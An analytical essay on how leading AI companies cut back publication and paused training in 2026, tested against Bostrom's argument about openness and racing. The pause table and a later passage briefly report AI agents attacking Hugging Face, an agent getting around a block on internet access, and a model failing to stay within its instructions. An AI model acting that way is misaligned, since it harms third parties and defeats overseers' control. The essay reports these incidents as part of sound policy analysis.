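The companies that limited access to their strongest models in 2026 had also stopped publishing much about how they built them. Several times that year, they also delayed or stopped training. In a 2017 paper, Bostrom thought a laboratory could share its work while advanced AI was far off and stop later, and that the leader in a close race might be unable to pause without giving up its lead. The companies' behavior supports his view on secrecy, but the evidence on pausing is more mixed.

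### How the laboratories closed

OpenAI's founders were discussing secrecy within weeks of announcing the laboratory. Somebody had sent Musk Scott Alexander's essay about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral and asked for his counterarguments. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever summarized the essay's warning in an email to Musk and others. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

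OpenAI (2024) published the exchange because Musk was suing it, claiming that its deal with Microsoft was a breach of contract (UPI, 2024). The email directly links OpenAI's thinking to an outside argument about openness, which was Alexander's, not Bostrom's. At the time, OpenAI was saying publicly that it would encourage its researchers to publish, but two of its founders had privately agreed that the sharing would not last.

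OpenAI gradually disclosed less about its models. In 2020 it withheld GPT-3's weights but published the model's size and a long description of it. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which its competitor OpenAI built its GPT models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the company held some papers back for six months and required several approvals before publication. Márquez and Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, write that the delay applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. One researcher doubted that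 Google would publish the transformer paper today. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The account is therefore stronger than one person's grievance, though it is still secondhand.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers added harder questions and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 2024 average may also have been unusually high, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives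 the 2023 average as 37.

### Safety secrets and business secrets

Secrecy about training methods can serve both safety and profit. Bostrom argues that anything that helps a rival catch up leaves the leader less time for safety work, so a company can sincerely cite both reasons for keeping its methods secret. Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from secrets that serve only one of these purposes.

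Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back papers in which Google's own models performed poorly. Preventing misuse can't be the reason, because a criminal gains nothing from knowing that Google's models did badly. DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. An attacker might exploit those, but researchers usually handle that risk by telling the developer privately and publishing once it has fixed them.

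Caution doesn't seem to explain the transparency scores. If companies kept secrets mainly because their models were dangerous, the developers of the strongest models should score lowest. According to Exame, the lowest scores, 14 each, went to xAI and to Midjourney, which makes an image generator, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle. IBM scored 95, though it isn't competing to build the strongest model and has less to lose by explaining its methods. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it had built its reputation on open-weight models, which anyone can download without learning much about how they were made.

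### Whether secrecy slowed rivals

Withholding methods does not seem to have given any leading AI company a lasting advantage. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google had only begun rolling out its Gemini 4 models in mid-October, so Carbon's lead probably lasted a month at most. On 17 November OpenAI said its new GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. A day later Google claimed first place on a coding index with another Gemini model. Each company chose the test it announced, but none was far ahead of the others.

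According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly estimates that only a few months usually separate the top American laboratories and that China's models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between closed and open-weight models at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can finish. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so Amodei may be overestimating the American lead.

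Bostrom listed the movement of staff and interns among the main ways that ideas spread, and many people have moved between the AI companies. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he led its closest rival. John Schulman signed OpenAI's 2024 reply to Musk, and by July 2026 he was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, which makes competing models. Even when a company withholds a paper, researchers who leave still know what worked. Rivals can also reach the same method independently, since they start from the same published research and test many of the same ideas.

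Secrecy may still have some effect. Nobody can observe how close the race would be if the leaders published everything, and companies with similar results could have different secrets of about equal value. The earlier estimate that GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months suggests the effect is modest. A two-month delay matters when companies are three months apart, but much less if the leader needs years to make its system safe. The loss to outside researchers is easier to see, because they can't check claims about data or methods that a company never describes.

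### The revised pledge and the pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is very close to Bostrom's reasoning, although nothing indicates that Anthropic took it from him. In a June report, as Fudan University summarizes it, Anthropic argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so laboratories in several countries should stop together and verify one another's compliance.

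Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work in 2026, without any such agreement.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | February to June | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Some training of its newest models for release | Two weeks in August | Stronger controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Some riskier training exercises | Several weeks in summer | Better alignment and security |
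| OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models | From late September until some time before 17 November | An agent got around a block on internet access |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | It did not reliably stay within its instructions |
| Anthropic | Main training of its next model | November to January, or longer | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |

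Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls OpenAI's autumn pause brief but says training had resumed only recently, after the company cut the models off from the internet. GPT-6.2 came out nearly two months after OpenAI gave up on 6.1. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both a commercial and a safety reason to hold back 6.1.

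Anthropic's winter delay covered pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security and planned to move more than 100 others. It also began training sensitive models on isolated machines. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

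### What the pauses cost

Bostrom's example was a laboratory that needs six months to add controls to a finished system but can't wait that long because a rival is close behind. None of the 2026 pauses stopped a company's progress for that long. The longest, on Mythos, delayed a public release for about four months while Anthropic kept using what it had learned. Even so, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter. Bostrom predicted this loss, but Anthropic accepted it and was back at the top of the index in November.

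If a company leads by three months, starting its next model six weeks late would use up about half of that lead, and doing so twice would use up all of it. Careful companies can therefore manage a short pause, perhaps several, but not an open-ended one. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one strong rival did not slow down to match them. The effect of Anthropic's training delay won't appear until the postponed models would have come out, so the company's November ranking is poor evidence that pausing does no competitive harm.

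Companies are also more willing to withhold models than to stop building them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use it to develop its successor, and outsiders know less about what the company has built.

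Anthropic began testing a partial remedy, a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study the model first.

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could verify any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The newsletter also found that Anthropic's October filing for its public share sale listed the training delay as a risk to investors, a month before Amodei presented it as an example of caution. The author still believes the delay was real, because false statements in such a filing carry legal penalties. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, so the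 delay did not deprive it of products to sell that season.

### Asking for a common rule

In the summer, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development together. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow improvements in AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

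The companies had agreed on much less than this suggests. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) cited foreign and domestic competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, Congress had passed no new law.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, proposes measures including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. If every American company has to wait, none loses ground to another, but Chinese laboratories would not be bound. A wait wouldn't stop all progress, but if each one did so for 90 days, an American lead of six to 12 months would cover only two to four waits.

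Whether that is enough depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei opposes a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause now, partly to show China that it is serious. If he is right about the time needed, Bostrom's worry would still apply to countries after a law had dealt with companies.

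David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would write rules that small ones can't afford. Amodei says the rules should apply only to developers of the strongest models, but leaves regulators to decide which models those are. The Chinese edition of UA.News' article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, adds that slower spending could make the companies' profits easier for investors to see. It also says that competitors who agree to slow down might be breaking cartel law, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A legal requirement to slow down would avoid that problem.

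The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before building models beyond each new level of intelligence. To measure progress, OpenAI would regularly publish its models' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A joint limit would need a common measure, because no company will hold back for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Companies could publish such a score, and let independent evaluators check it, without revealing how they train their models.
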